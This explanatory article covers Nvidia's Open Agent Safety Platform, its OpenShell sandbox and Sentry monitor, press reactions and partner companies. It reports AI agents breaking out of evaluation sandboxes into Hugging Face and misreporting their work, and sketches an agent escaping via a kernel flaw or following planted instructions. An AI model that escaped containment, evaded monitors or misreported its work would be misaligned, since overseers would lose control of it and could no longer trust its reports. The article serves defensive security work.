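# The companies working with Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform

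## What Nvidia launched in September 2026

The Open Agent Safety Platform combines software and a hardware design to limit what AI agents can do. Nvidia, the American company best known for the chips that many AI models run on, launched it on 28 September 2026 and said that more than 100 organizations were already working with it. The platform's two main parts are OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell runs agents inside a closed software environment and enforces rules on what they may reach. Sentry monitors agents, and Nvidia designed it to run on a separate chip where they cannot interfere with it. On launch day, anyone could download OpenShell, while Sentry was a published plan without a release date.

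### Why an agent needs limits

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run code, use files and networks, and carry out a task in many steps. If an employee asks how to find late orders, a chatbot returns text, but an agent can log in to the company's database, pull out the orders, write a short program to sort them and email the result to a manager. The model chooses each step after it receives the result of the last one. In a technical post on OpenShell, Nvidia (2026) writes that over hours of work an agent may also download code, build new tools, request more privileges and start other agents to help with the task.

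An agent needs access to do all of this, and the same access lets it do damage. An agent that can correct a file can usually delete it too, and one with a network connection can send data to the wrong place. Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, extend the risk to systems far beyond the machine the agent runs on, because an agent with a database password can do anything that database account can do.

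Telling an agent to behave is a weak protection because the agent may depart from its operator's instructions, which Nvidia calls "agent drift". According to *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026), the company attributes drift to ambiguous prompts, policy restrictions, bugs, missing tools and very long tasks. Any of these can cause drift without an attacker or a malicious model.

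The launch followed a summer of such cases. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* also cites reports from the same few weeks by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. In its launch post, Nvidia (2026) argued that the controls on an agent have to be independent of the agent, and compared the problem with the early web. Browsers made the web safer by isolating each page in its own tab, so a rogue page could not infect the rest of the computer.

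The comparison with browser tabs holds for isolation, but a web page can do most of its job inside its tab. An agent is useful mainly for what it does outside its sandbox, in other people's files and databases. Much of the engineering in OpenShell therefore deals with what may pass in and out of the sandbox.

### OpenShell, followed through one task

OpenShell, which Nvidia first released as open-source software in March 2026, is a runtime, the software that starts a program (here, an agent) and keeps it running. Its rules apply at the level of the system, outside the model and the application, according to dig.watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents*. That basic idea has not changed since. In an early post, Nvidia called OpenShell an "early preview" and listed three components. Nvidia's current product page, *OpenShell*, lists four: a policy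 prover, a gateway, sandboxes and supervisors.

Suppose a retailer wants an agent to write a weekly report on late orders. The agent has to read the order database but has no reason to change it. The retailer does not want the agent to hold the password.

The retailer first writes this down as a policy. OpenShell denies access by default, so the policy only has to list what the agent may do: save files in one working folder, send read requests to the order database, and contact the model. The policy is a plain text file with sections such as "filesystem_policy" and "network_policies". According to Nvidia's *Which open-source agent runtime lets me define security policies* (2026), a compliance officer should be able to read it without understanding operating system internals.

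People who read policies miss things, however, and the policy prover is meant to catch what they miss. The retailer sets a ceiling, for example that no agent may change financial records, and the prover uses formal logic to compare the policy with it. Testing covers only the requests that someone tries, whereas the prover covers every action the policy permits. It either proves that all of those actions are within the ceiling or produces a specific one that is not.

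Suppose a colleague adds access to an invoicing service because the report needs customer names, and the service's standard permissions include editing invoices. The retailer's own rules don't mention editing, but the prover would still return the edit as a counterexample, because it also checks access that service providers contribute. Its guarantee covers only the permissions that Nvidia's software models, and the prover doesn't check whether the ceiling itself is sensible. If the ceiling allows agents to change the order database, a policy that allows this will pass.

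Next, the gateway creates a sandbox for the agent and applies the policy. According to Nvidia's technical post on OpenShell, one rack of its Vera processors can run over 11,000 agent environments at once. At that scale, a company needs one place to start and stop agents and change their rules, though a single agent would hardly need a separate component for this. The gateway also separates the workspaces and permissions of teams that share the same machines.

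The agent now starts work inside its sandbox, a closed software environment that limits which files, programs and networks it can reach. OpenShell enforces these limits through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file or a connection. The limits also apply to code the agent writes and to any further processes it launches. If the reporting agent writes a script to sort the orders, and the script tries to open the payroll folder, the kernel blocks the script just as it would block the agent. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which a developer can let a coding agent edit and test freely in one repository (the folder that holds a project's code) without approving every step, while the rest of the computer stays off limits.

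The order database is outside the sandbox, so the agent's requests to it have to pass through the supervisor. The supervisor runs separately from the sandbox and checks each outgoing request against the policy. An ordinary network block applies to the database's whole address, so it would either make the report impossible or allow writes as well as reads.

The supervisor can inspect the request itself. In HTTP, the protocol of the web, a request to fetch data normally has the label GET, while a request to change data has a label such as POST or DELETE. Nvidia's early post describes checks on this label, and on the destination, the path and the program that sends the request. So the supervisor lets the agent fetch last week's late orders but blocks it from marking an order as delivered, even though both requests go to the same address.

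This fine control works for three kinds of traffic, once the operator has configured it: HTTP, GraphQL (a query language for web services) and the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to tools). A database that accepts only its own protocol would presumably need a web interface before the retailer could apply the same rule to it.

The agent has only a placeholder for the database password. When it sends a request to the database, the supervisor checks that the agent may contact the database and use that credential, then replaces the placeholder with the real password. If the agent copies its credentials into the report by mistake, or follows a planted instruction to send them to a stranger, it reveals only the useless placeholder.

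In its early post, Nvidia promised that an agent cannot leak credentials or private data "even if compromised". That is plausible for credentials, given the substitution. For private data, the promise depends on the policy, because Nvidia states later in the post that the agent cannot move data out of its sandbox unless the policy explicitly allows it. If a retailer lets the agent read customers' addresses and send email to anyone, the agent could email the addresses to the wrong person without any part of OpenShell malfunctioning.

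### Sentry, the watchdog on a separate chip

In Nvidia's design, OpenShell and the agents both run on the server's main processor. An agent that exploited a flaw in the kernel might gain control of the host, the computer underneath the sandbox, and could then switch off the software restricting it. Nvidia designed Sentry for this case. Sentry uses out-of-band enforcement, which means enforcing rules from a place the monitored agent cannot reach or change.

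Sentry runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a chip that handles a server's network traffic separately from its main processor. Nvidia sells its DPUs under the name BlueField.

A network chip makes sense in this design because the model that chooses an agent's next step runs on a different server from the agent. For every step, the agent sends a message to the model over the network and gets an answer back. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD, a data center system, the BlueField-4 chip sits on the only path from the agent's server to the model. An agent that avoided the chip would lose its connection to the model and could no longer choose what to do next.

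In a post of 21 October, Nvidia (2026) describes what happens on the chip. One program, DOCA Tower, decrypts the agent's traffic, inspects it in both directions and compares requests with the operator's rules. Another program, DOCA Argus, reads the server's memory from outside, so Sentry does not have to rely on what the agent or the host reports. It can help show whether the software around the agent is still what the operator approved, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints. Specialized AI models classify the agent's messages to detect drift from its assigned task. Nvidia says that when Sentry detects a violation, the chip can quarantine the agent within milliseconds. The records stay on the DPU in a form that shows any tampering.

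Suppose the retailer's agent has escaped its sandbox and found a real database password in another program's files. The supervisor no longer stands between the agent and the database. But the agent's messages to the model still cross the BlueField-4, and Nvidia's diagram shows its traffic to tools and data crossing it too. Sentry could detect the attempt to change the orders on either route. Covering both is important because a script the agent has already started can keep deleting records without another message to the model.

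Some of these checks are more reliable than others. A rule against writing to the order database gives the same result every time, but a model that classifies messages will sometimes miss a harmful one or flag a harmless one. A quarantine within milliseconds also leaves no time for a person to review the decision first. The "only path" claim depends on how the data center is built and connected. Nvidia makes the claim about its own system, and a company that puts a BlueField-4 into a server with a second route to the model would not have the same protection.

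### What a company could obtain, and when

At launch the two parts were at very different stages. OpenShell had left its preview, and *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported Nvidia's statement that it was now broadly available as open source. TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) pointed readers to the code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, so a company could start using OpenShell on 28 September without asking or telling Nvidia.

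Sentry was part of a reference design, a published plan for a system that others can build, rather than a product on sale. Mascellino describes Sentry as an optional layer, and a company can run OpenShell without it. Sentry is easy to mistake for a finished product because Nvidia writes in the present tense that it monitors agents and enforces policies.

Nvidia appears not to have released Sentry by the beginning of December 2026. In October, at its GTC conference in Berlin, the company announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) describes this as a combination of Nvidia's processors, BlueField-4 DPUs and security software to build, monitor and constrain agents, so it is largely the September design under another name. Nvidia published its detailed post on Sentry at the same time. In that post, it suggests that readers who want to experiment turn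 next to DOCA, its existing toolkit for programming its DPUs, rather than offering a copy of Sentry. The companion post on OpenShell links to OpenShell's code and deployment documentation. On 1 December Nvidia (2026) announced more OpenShell adopters, and its summary of that day's news does not mention Sentry.

Delgado announced the same day that a test version of OpenShell would reach the Windows app of Perplexity, an AI search company, later that week. An ordinary Windows computer has no BlueField-4, so an agent there runs under OpenShell alone.

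## How Nvidia, the press and sceptics described the launch

Nvidia launched the platform during a debate about whether AI development should slow down. ABC News, in *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026), named Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX among the leaders who had warned that AI could escape human control. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'People Need To Have Confidence In AI'*, Altman, Amodei and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed "pacing" the most advanced AI in the same fortnight as the launch, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned. On 25 September OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models. Nvidia introduced its platform three days later. *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes it as a way to prevent breaches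 without curbing development.

### Nvidia: a layer of trust for agents

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, does not think safety requires a slowdown. According to the Bloomberg report, he treats safety as an engineering challenge rather than a matter for more regulation or global coordination, and he has pushed back on the idea that AI could lead to human extinction. But he wants rigorous testing. A few days before the launch, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that labs should not ship models they cannot control, and he backed the use of auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He also called the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, irresponsible.

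In his launch statement on X, Huang wrote that AI will bring benefits for generations, but that its "full promise can only be realized when people have confidence" that companies build it to be safe and deploy it responsibly. According to Kanchwala, Huang also denied that companies must choose between innovation and trust, and described safety as the way to win that trust. In this view, safety work speeds AI up because people will not give important tasks to agents they distrust.

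In its launch post, Nvidia cites the history of the web as evidence for this. In the 1990s, a website could run code on a visitor's machine, steal private information or infect the computer with a virus, but people loved the web anyway. Encrypted connections came next, with a lock icon to show users when a connection was safe, followed by browser tabs that isolate each page. Nvidia credits these protections with making online commerce possible and names Amazon, Google, Netflix and Meta as companies that grew on top of them.

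Nvidia argues that browsers made the web secure by no longer trusting the code in web pages and running honest and malicious pages under the same restrictions, rather than by asking developers to promise good behavior. It wants companies to treat agents the same way. Labs can keep training models to follow instructions, but the protection should still work when a model ignores them.

Nvidia also blames the summer's breakouts on a combination of tools, time, ambiguous instructions and agents' tendency to think "outside the box", rather than on any single new capability. If that is right, the problem extends well beyond the labs, because any company that gives an agent a long task, a set of tools and vague instructions creates the same conditions.

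That is one reason for Nvidia to describe the layer as something the industry has to share, and the web comparison suggests another. An encrypted connection works only if the browser and the website follow the same standard, so no firm could have secured the web alone. Nvidia had made a similar argument about agents in July, when it and more than 30 other organizations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that shares open tools for securing software and AI agents. Nvidia argued in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that safety depends on both the model and everything around it: identity, permissions, guardrails, logs, evaluation and the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Different companies usually make these parts. Nvidia added that many defenders can inspect, test and improve the tools if they are open.

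Nvidia's contributions to the alliance included open models, data and the NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agent project, a research framework for building harnesses. The framework aims to make an agent's behavior easier to trace and audit. Nvidia also sought collaboration in the September launch. "We want to engage everybody to work with us," Justin Boitano, its vice president in charge of enterprise computing, told reporters.

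The September post condenses Nvidia's approach into five principles. They appear in a summary that Nvidia generated with its own Nemotron model:

- Verifiable policy, the job of OpenShell's policy prover.
- Out-of-band enforcement, the reason for Sentry's separate chip.
- Control of the path to the model, which lets an operator stop an agent by cutting the connection.
- Agent authority that scales with visibility into reasoning. This presumably means that operators should give an agent more freedom only as they become able to see why it acts. A retailer might let any agent read its order database, but reserve the right to change orders for agents whose reasoning it can follow.
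- Shared responsibility among labs, enterprises and hardware providers.

In cloud computing, "shared responsibility" means that the provider secures the data center and the customer secures what it runs there. Agents involve a third party. For the retailer's weekly report on late orders, the lab trains and tests the model, the retailer decides which data the agent may read, and the hardware maker supplies a chip from which to monitor the agent. None of them can easily do another's part. For example, the lab does not know which of the retailer's folders contain payroll records, and the retailer cannot retrain the model.

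The principle also makes the retailer, not Nvidia, responsible if the retailer's policy is too loose and the agent does damage while following it.

### Analysts: a chip company moves into security

Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst, was more interested in what the launch meant for Nvidia. In *Nvidia built the AI factory. Now it's building the locks*, Kerravala (2026) writes that the company has built the most important computing platform of the era, yet nobody has thought of it as a security company. He argues that the launch should change that. He thinks security should be as big a part of Nvidia as computing and networking, and that the platform puts it at the center of the company's AI strategy.

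Kerravala thinks Nvidia is building on technology it already has. BlueField and DOCA, the chip and toolkit Sentry depends on, have been around for years. So have Morpheus, a framework for finding threats in large flows of data, Confidential Computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, and NeMo Guardrails, which lets developers restrict what a chatbot will discuss. The Open Agent Safety Platform carries Nvidia's own name, whereas until now Nvidia has mostly supplied technology for products sold under other companies' brands. Palo Alto, Check Point and Fortinet sell security products that can run on Nvidia's technology, and their customers may never think about whose technology it is.

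Kerravala also gives a less flattering reason for Nvidia to take security seriously: attackers can target its own software. In 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed NvidiaScape, a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that let a program escape its container, the package that separates it from the rest of the machine. Nearly every AI workload runs on Nvidia's code, so he regards such a flaw as a risk to the whole industry. He had already been urging Nvidia to say more about its part in securing AI.

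The financial press was less enthusiastic about the engineering when it described the same expansion. Bloomberg presented the launch as part of Nvidia's rapid move beyond chips, and noted that the company had agreed earlier in September to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion. Hugging Face was the best-known victim of the kind of incident Nvidia now proposed to prevent. In Fortune, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) focused on Huang as the leading opponent of "AI doomerism", with Nvidia "stepping in" to prevent more breaches by agents.

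### What the news reports took from Nvidia, and what they added

Most headlines focused on misbehaving agents. *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Uko, 2026) and *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) both used the word "rogue", as did TechSpot. *Nvidia launches new AI safety program* (Hale, 2026) described models escaping their sandboxes. Nvidia calls much of this behavior "drift", which suggests a company that has lost control of its own software rather than the hostile intruder suggested by "rogue".

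Bloomberg's report and *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) came closest to presenting the platform as a defense against attacks on companies. Both opened with Nvidia's claim about the Hugging Face breach. Because OpenAI's agents broke into a company's systems in that breach, the claim could easily be taken to mean that the platform blocks autonomous AI attacks on corporate networks. Five of the reports compare as follows.

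| Report | What the opening stresses | What the reporter adds to Nvidia's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mascellino | Enforceable controls on agents, from testing through deployment | Earlier guidance on agents from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre |
| The Straits Times (Bloomberg) | Nvidia's claim about the Hugging Face breach | Questions to Boitano at a briefing, Huang's recent remarks, the purchase of Hugging Face |
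| Kobie | Nvidia's claim about the Hugging Face breach | Later incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and a model OpenAI decided not to release |
| ABC News | Software to prevent incidents like those that AI firms had disclosed | The dispute between Huang and the executives who want a slowdown |
| Kanchwala | Huang's statement about trust | A list of objections |

Mascellino follows Nvidia's release most closely but carefully attributes its claims. His one addition is the British guidance, which warns that agents can have broad access to systems and data, and that their speed can make unexpected behavior harder to detect. The guidance supports Nvidia's account of the problem but does not address whether the product solves it.

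Kitson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents*, also stays close to the company's description, stating as fact that the system can immediately quarantine an AI that exceeds its limits. The subtitle of Uko's article likewise presents quarantine in milliseconds as fact, without attributing the figure to Nvidia as Mascellino does.

Bloomberg's report contains the most original reporting, because its reporters could question Boitano. But it describes the platform as two open-source software tools that Nvidia is "rolling out" and calls Sentry a new product, so someone who read only Bloomberg could reasonably have concluded that both parts were ready to use. SecurityWeek's opening sentence, which Slashdot reposted in *Nvidia Unveils AI Agent Safety Platform With Hardware-Based Watchdog* (2026), more exactly describes the platform as a combination of open-source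 software and a reference design.

The reports differ in the same way about the partner companies. Mascellino writes that more than 100 organizations are "working with" the platform, while Abinaya writes that they "back" it. Kobie refers to "support" from Anthropic, Palantir and others, and ABC News to "dozens of companies" that partnered with Nvidia on the project. These terms describe different kinds of involvement. A company can back an idea without writing any code for it, and engineers who build on OpenShell may have no opinion about Nvidia's plans for the industry.

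### Sceptics: well-known names and an unfinished system

A sceptic would say that Nvidia has gathered famous names around a half-finished, untested system. Kanchwala comes closest to making that whole case, in a section of her article headed "What's the catch?". She accepts the engineering logic, writing that nobody should ask an agent to police itself and that an agent will find it harder to talk its way around hardware. But she objects that Nvidia sells the chips driving the race it promises to make safer, that partners still have to turn a reference design into products, and that Sentry works only with Nvidia's own chips for now.

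Sentry was still unreleased, so some of the listed partners may have been working with only one half of the platform, or with a plan for the other half.

Neither Mascellino nor Bloomberg cites an independent trial. The figure for quarantine speed and the claim about Hugging Face both come from Nvidia. About Sentry, Boitano said only that Nvidia believes the extra layer will make it safe to test the most capable systems. New products normally lack outside tests at launch, but this is more awkward for a safety product whose maker is already saying which disaster it would have prevented.

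Sceptics can also point to Bloomberg's report that Boitano would not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI planned to monitor their training runs with the system, and referred the question to the two companies. Anthropic is on Nvidia's list of partners and OpenAI is not, although Kanchwala reports that both OpenAI and Nvidia say OpenAI is involved. A lab could therefore be listed as a partner without having committed to using the platform on its most capable models. Infosecurity Magazine had raised a related doubt in July with the headline "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names".

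A company can be a partner without agreeing with Huang on how much caution is needed. The heads of Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceX, all partners, had recently called for more caution than he thinks necessary. The companies may regard better sandboxes as useful at any speed of development.

Kanchwala's deepest objection is that "containment is not alignment". Containment keeps an agent within the limits set by the organization that runs it, while alignment means the model tries to do what its developers and users intend. An agent can be misaligned even inside the sandbox. The retailer's agent, for example, has permission to read the orders and write a report. If it misses half the late orders and then describes the report as complete, it breaks no rule that OpenShell enforces. Nvidia acknowledges that some of the agents in the summer's incidents misreported what they had done.

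She concludes that the platform is a step in the right direction, but no substitute for the harder conversation about how fast companies should build frontier systems. Nvidia could reply, using its own browser analogy, that secure tabs made the web much safer even though the pages inside them can still contain lies.

### Three open questions

The significance of Nvidia's partner list depends on what an organization has to do to be counted as working with the platform. The list is good evidence that a common layer is forming if most of the partners have built OpenShell into products that people use, but if most have only lent a name or agreed to take a look, it shows more about Nvidia's contacts.

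Kerravala admires a system in which one supplier covers every level, but customers may not want to depend on Nvidia so heavily that they can't leave. Nvidia says OpenShell can extend to Arm and Intel processors, whereas Sentry needs a BlueField chip.

Boitano's claim is about a lab containing its own agents during tests. The platform might not stop somebody else's agents from attacking a company's network, because the attacker chooses what software those agents run in.

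## AI developers and business software companies: what they connect to the platform

Companies that build or sell agents have a reason to work with Nvidia, because their customers have to decide how much access to give those agents. The table shows what eleven of these companies had connected to the platform, or planned to connect, as of early December 2026.

| Company | Product | Part of the platform | Stage |
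|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Managed Agents | OpenShell and BlueField | Announced; Red Hat has tested the OpenShell part |
| SpaceXAI | Cursor coding agents, Grok models | Not specified | In use, according to Nvidia |
| Salesforce | Slack | OpenShell | Built by September |
| SAP | Joule Studio and SAP's other agents | OpenShell | Under way in June |
| ServiceNow | Arc, a desktop agent | OpenShell | Built, but also "coming" |
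| Perplexity | Portable Computer | OpenShell | Test version due in the first week of December |
| Nous Research | Probably Hermes Agent | OpenShell | Adopted, according to Nvidia |
| Databricks, EY, IBM, Palantir | None named | OpenShell | Adopted, according to Nvidia |

Most of what is known about this work comes from Nvidia, sometimes in a single sentence.

### Anthropic: a sandbox on the customer's side

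Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents. It splits each agent into a control loop, which exchanges messages with the model and passes on its requests to use tools, and a sandbox, where the tools run. At the September launch, Nvidia said that adding OpenShell and BlueField lets business customers control what an agent can reach from inside the sandbox.

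Separating the sandbox from the agent loop lets customers control the sandbox while Anthropic runs the loop. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers can run the sandbox on their own machines or through a provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. OpenShell is therefore one of several options.

Red Hat, a business software company whose engineers help maintain OpenShell, has published a detailed account of using OpenShell with Anthropic's cloud. The cloud kept a queue of tasks, and a program on Red Hat's side, called the worker, collected each task, ran the commands and sent back the results. Anthropic makes customers responsible for securing the worker's environment, including isolation, network rules and the protection of credentials. Red Hat did this by running the worker in a new OpenShell sandbox for each session. It didn't have to change Anthropic's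 worker, and the setup ran on both a laptop and a cluster of servers.

OpenShell can also identify each program inside a sandbox by a digital fingerprint of its file, so a customer can let the agent's own software connect to GitHub but block curl, a common download tool, from doing so. If the agent followed a malicious instruction that someone had planted, it could not get around the rule simply by running curl.

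Red Hat overstates the protection when it writes that the customer's data and results stay on the customer's own machines. By its own description, the worker sends results back to Anthropic, and a model can't reason about orders it has not received. If the retailer's agent reads a list of late orders to decide which ones to mention, that list goes to Anthropic's cloud. The arrangement does protect the passwords and the data that the agent has no reason to read.

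Red Hat describes its work as an early validation, not yet a product feature. Its test covered only OpenShell, so the evidence for the BlueField part is still Nvidia's brief description.

A later change at Anthropic may let BlueField see more of an agent's traffic. On 12 November, the company opened a private test of a version of Claude Managed Agents that customers can run in their own cloud or data center, described in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (Anthropic, 2026). The parts that customers can now run include the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history, according to *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026). When the harness ran at Anthropic, a BlueField chip in the customer's server could see commands arrive and results leave, but not the harness's full exchange with the model. If the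 customer runs the harness, that exchange would presumably cross the customer's network, where Nvidia wants Sentry to inspect it.

*Supported Agents*, a page of Nvidia's OpenShell documentation, lists Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as working "out of the box" with the default policy and an Anthropic key. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because the page also lists OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, although users have to write their own policy for it. OpenAI is not on Nvidia's partner list, and anyone can put an agent in an OpenShell sandbox without asking the company that made it.

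The better evidence is that Anthropic agreed to appear as a partner at all. *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed out of that alliance in July.

### SpaceXAI: one sentence from Nvidia

Nvidia said at launch that SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, uses the platform with Cursor coding agents and Grok models. Nvidia is the only source for this.

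Cursor's coding agents write programs and then run them, often before anyone has read the code, so they are natural candidates for a sandbox. Grok's connection is less clear, because OpenShell is a sandbox for agents and Grok is a family of models. SpaceXAI might run Grok-based agents in OpenShell for its customers, or it might use the platform to test new versions of Grok before release. Testing Grok this way would be a much bigger commitment, and close to what Boitano hoped labs would do. Nvidia refers only to the platform as a whole, so it is also unclear whether SpaceXAI is involved with Sentry.

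### Salesforce: a person decides in Slack

Salesforce sells customer management software and owns Slack, the workplace messaging service. Its connection addresses a practical problem with OpenShell's design, which denies access by default. An agent will sooner or later need something the policy doesn't allow, and someone then has to decide whether to allow it, preferably without opening a configuration file.

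Suppose the retailer's agent is writing its weekly report and finds 400 late orders. It tries to contact the delivery company's tracking service to find out where the parcels are. The policy lists the order database and the model, but no delivery company. The supervisor checks the request and blocks it because no rule permits it.

According to Red Hat, OpenShell groups repeated blocked requests that involve the same program and destination, then drafts a policy change with a confidence score. If the agent tried to look up all 400 parcels, the retailer's staff should therefore get one proposal instead of 400 alerts.

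Mascellino reports that users can approve or reject an agent's requests for additional permissions in Slack. Each request presumably includes much the same information as the draft: the agent, the service it is trying to reach, and the program it would use. The manager of the retailer's shipping team might recognize the delivery company and approve the request. The new permission then becomes part of the policy, and the supervisor allows the agent's next attempt. If the manager refuses, the block stays in place and the report goes out without the locations.

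OpenShell records what agents do, and the Slack integration shows users this activity along with audit events, the log entries that matter for a later review. If the delivery company complained a month later about thousands of automated lookups, the retailer could check the record to see when the agent first tried to connect and what it did once it had permission.

This is a sensible use of a human reviewer, since the agent waits for an answer and the reviewer sees a specific request. But it depends on the reviewer's judgment. Delivery services usually let customers cancel shipments as well as track them, and a shipping manager might not notice that a proposal covers both. People who get many such requests also tend to approve them out of habit. The policy prover can catch the first mistake if the retailer's ceiling forbids changes to shipments and someone checks the amended policy before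 it takes effect.

Slack also needs protection, because anyone who takes over the manager's account can widen the agent's permissions. Many agents now read and post messages in Slack, and they must not be able to press the approval button themselves.

Nvidia presents the integration as finished. It describes controlling OpenShell agents from Slack, which doesn't imply that Salesforce runs its own agents in OpenShell. Salesforce's agents come from Agentforce, its platform for building them. In March, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Expands AI Agent Ecosystem With New Toolkit for Adobe, SAP, Salesforce*, Salesforce was working on a reference design in which employees talk to Agentforce agents through Slack. Salesforce's own account of the partnership, aimed at regulated industries, presents the Nemotron family of models as the main Nvidia technology. The information about the approval step in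 Slack comes from Nvidia.

### SAP: two checks on every agent

Many large companies keep their accounts, purchasing and supply chain records in SAP's software, so a mistake by an SAP agent could be expensive. At SAP's Sapphire conference, Nvidia announced that SAP was building OpenShell into its AI platform as the security layer for all its agents. These include the agents customers build in Joule Studio, SAP's environment for creating and managing agents.

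Nvidia divides the checking between OpenShell, which checks whether an action can run safely, and SAP's Joule Studio runtime, which checks whether the action should happen at all. For example, an OpenShell policy can allow an agent that orders packaging to create orders in the purchasing system and do nothing else. If the agent orders ten times the usual amount, and the company requires a director's signature for orders of that size, OpenShell would still let the request through because it goes to a permitted address in a permitted form. SAP's software manages the roles and approval rules, so it is much better placed to stop the order.

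Of the connections here, this one best addresses the complaint that an agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox. It can't remove the problem, because an agent can still place a foolish order below the signature limit.

SAP also contributes engineering. Its staff work with Nvidia's on OpenShell's code, concentrating on four things that large companies need:

- making the runtime harder to break
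- modeling policies
- connecting OpenShell to the systems that record who each employee is and what they may do
- adding points where auditing and governance tools can attach

The last two matter most for an agent that acts for a particular employee. If the retailer's agent works for a junior buyer, it should have the buyer's permissions and lose them when the buyer leaves. The original OpenShell policy covers folders and network addresses but contains little about people.

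On 1 June Nvidia (2026) wrote that SAP "is embedding" OpenShell in the Joule Studio runtime, so the work was not yet complete. Nvidia also promised that NemoClaw, its blueprint for building agents that run in OpenShell, would become available in Joule Studio, so that customers would not have to design the security around an agent from scratch. These details all come from Nvidia, but SAP was at least willing to present the partnership to its own customers, since Huang joined the keynote of SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, by video at the same conference.

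### ServiceNow: an agent on the employee's computer

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal work such as IT requests. Its agent, Arc, runs on an employee's desktop, where it may have access to contracts, saved passwords and anything else the employee has open. Delgado writes that ServiceNow built Arc "from the ground up" on OpenShell and relies on OpenShell to enforce policy on the local machine.

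That would make Arc one of the deepest uses of OpenShell by any partner, since removing OpenShell would mean rebuilding part of the product. Nvidia's two descriptions of the work leave its status unclear. In June Nvidia wrote that ServiceNow had already secured the agent, then known as Project Arc, with OpenShell, but Delgado's December post lists Arc among the products to which OpenShell "is coming". ServiceNow may have finished the engineering but not yet delivered it to all its customers.

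### The other adopters Nvidia named in December

On 1 December Nvidia named ServiceNow again as one of the American companies that had adopted OpenShell, along with Perplexity, Nous Research, Palantir, IBM, Databricks and EY. Nvidia didn't link any of these companies to a product in its summary of the announcement, so "adopted" could mean that a company sells a product with OpenShell inside, or that one of its teams has started to use it.

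Perplexity's case is the most concrete. According to Delgado, the Windows app that was about to get OpenShell is part of Portable Computer, the company's platform for agents that run on a user's own machine. Windows takes extra work because OpenShell's sandbox, as Red Hat describes it, relies on security features of the Linux kernel. In its June release, Nvidia said that Microsoft was adding features to Windows to identify and contain agents, and that OpenShell would apply its policies on top of those features. Nvidia also planned for OpenShell to disguise personal information in questions sent to models in the cloud. That would suit a personal agent, but Delgado describes only a sandbox with rules that the user sets.

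Nous Research develops Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that people can install themselves. Nvidia's documentation for NemoClaw shows Hermes connected to a system that includes OpenShell's gateway, policy engine and credential store, so Hermes is probably the product for which the company is listed. A ready-made sandbox is particularly useful for Hermes because hobbyists who install it at home don't have a security team to build one.

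In June Nvidia said that Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies, was integrating Nemotron models into AI FDE, a platform whose agents carry out complex tasks and can serve systems with no outside connection. That project does not concern the Open Agent Safety Platform. Nvidia discussed OpenShell at length in the same release but used other companies as examples. OpenShell blocks connections by default, which might suit Palantir's isolated systems. In its December summary, Nvidia added only the word "adopted."

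IBM was in the Open Secure AI Alliance from the start, according to Sweezy, and Nvidia named it as a partner at the September launch. IBM owns Red Hat, which plans to build OpenShell into its own AI platform. IBM's adoption could largely be Red Hat's work, but Nvidia listed the two companies separately in September, so Nvidia may be referring to a different IBM project.

Databricks sells a platform for storing and analyzing company data. Nvidia did not name it at the launch, so it may be a newer partner. An agent that answers questions from a company's data needs permission to read some tables but not to change them, much like the retailer's reporting agent. Such an agent would fit easily with OpenShell, but this is a guess about what Databricks has done.

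EY, an accounting and consulting firm, may run its own staff's agents in OpenShell, for example on audit or tax work with confidential client files. Or it may recommend and install OpenShell for clients, which could lead to many more adopters.

### What the companies gain, and what Nvidia gains

The companies want customers to trust their agents with real work. Salesforce argues that agents in regulated businesses must run securely, use properly governed data and take actions inside the business, not just generate answers. In practice, trust often depends on whether a customer's security department approves the purchase. That department can read OpenShell's code, or rely on others who have, but it would have to trust a vendor's private sandbox without that check. Using OpenShell also saves the vendor the cost of building its own sandbox.

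If OpenShell spreads, security staff at a company that uses agents from SAP and ServiceNow could also learn one way of writing policies and apply it to both. This depends on how much the vendors show their customers. If a vendor chooses the policy itself and keeps it hidden, the customer would have to trust the vendor much as before.

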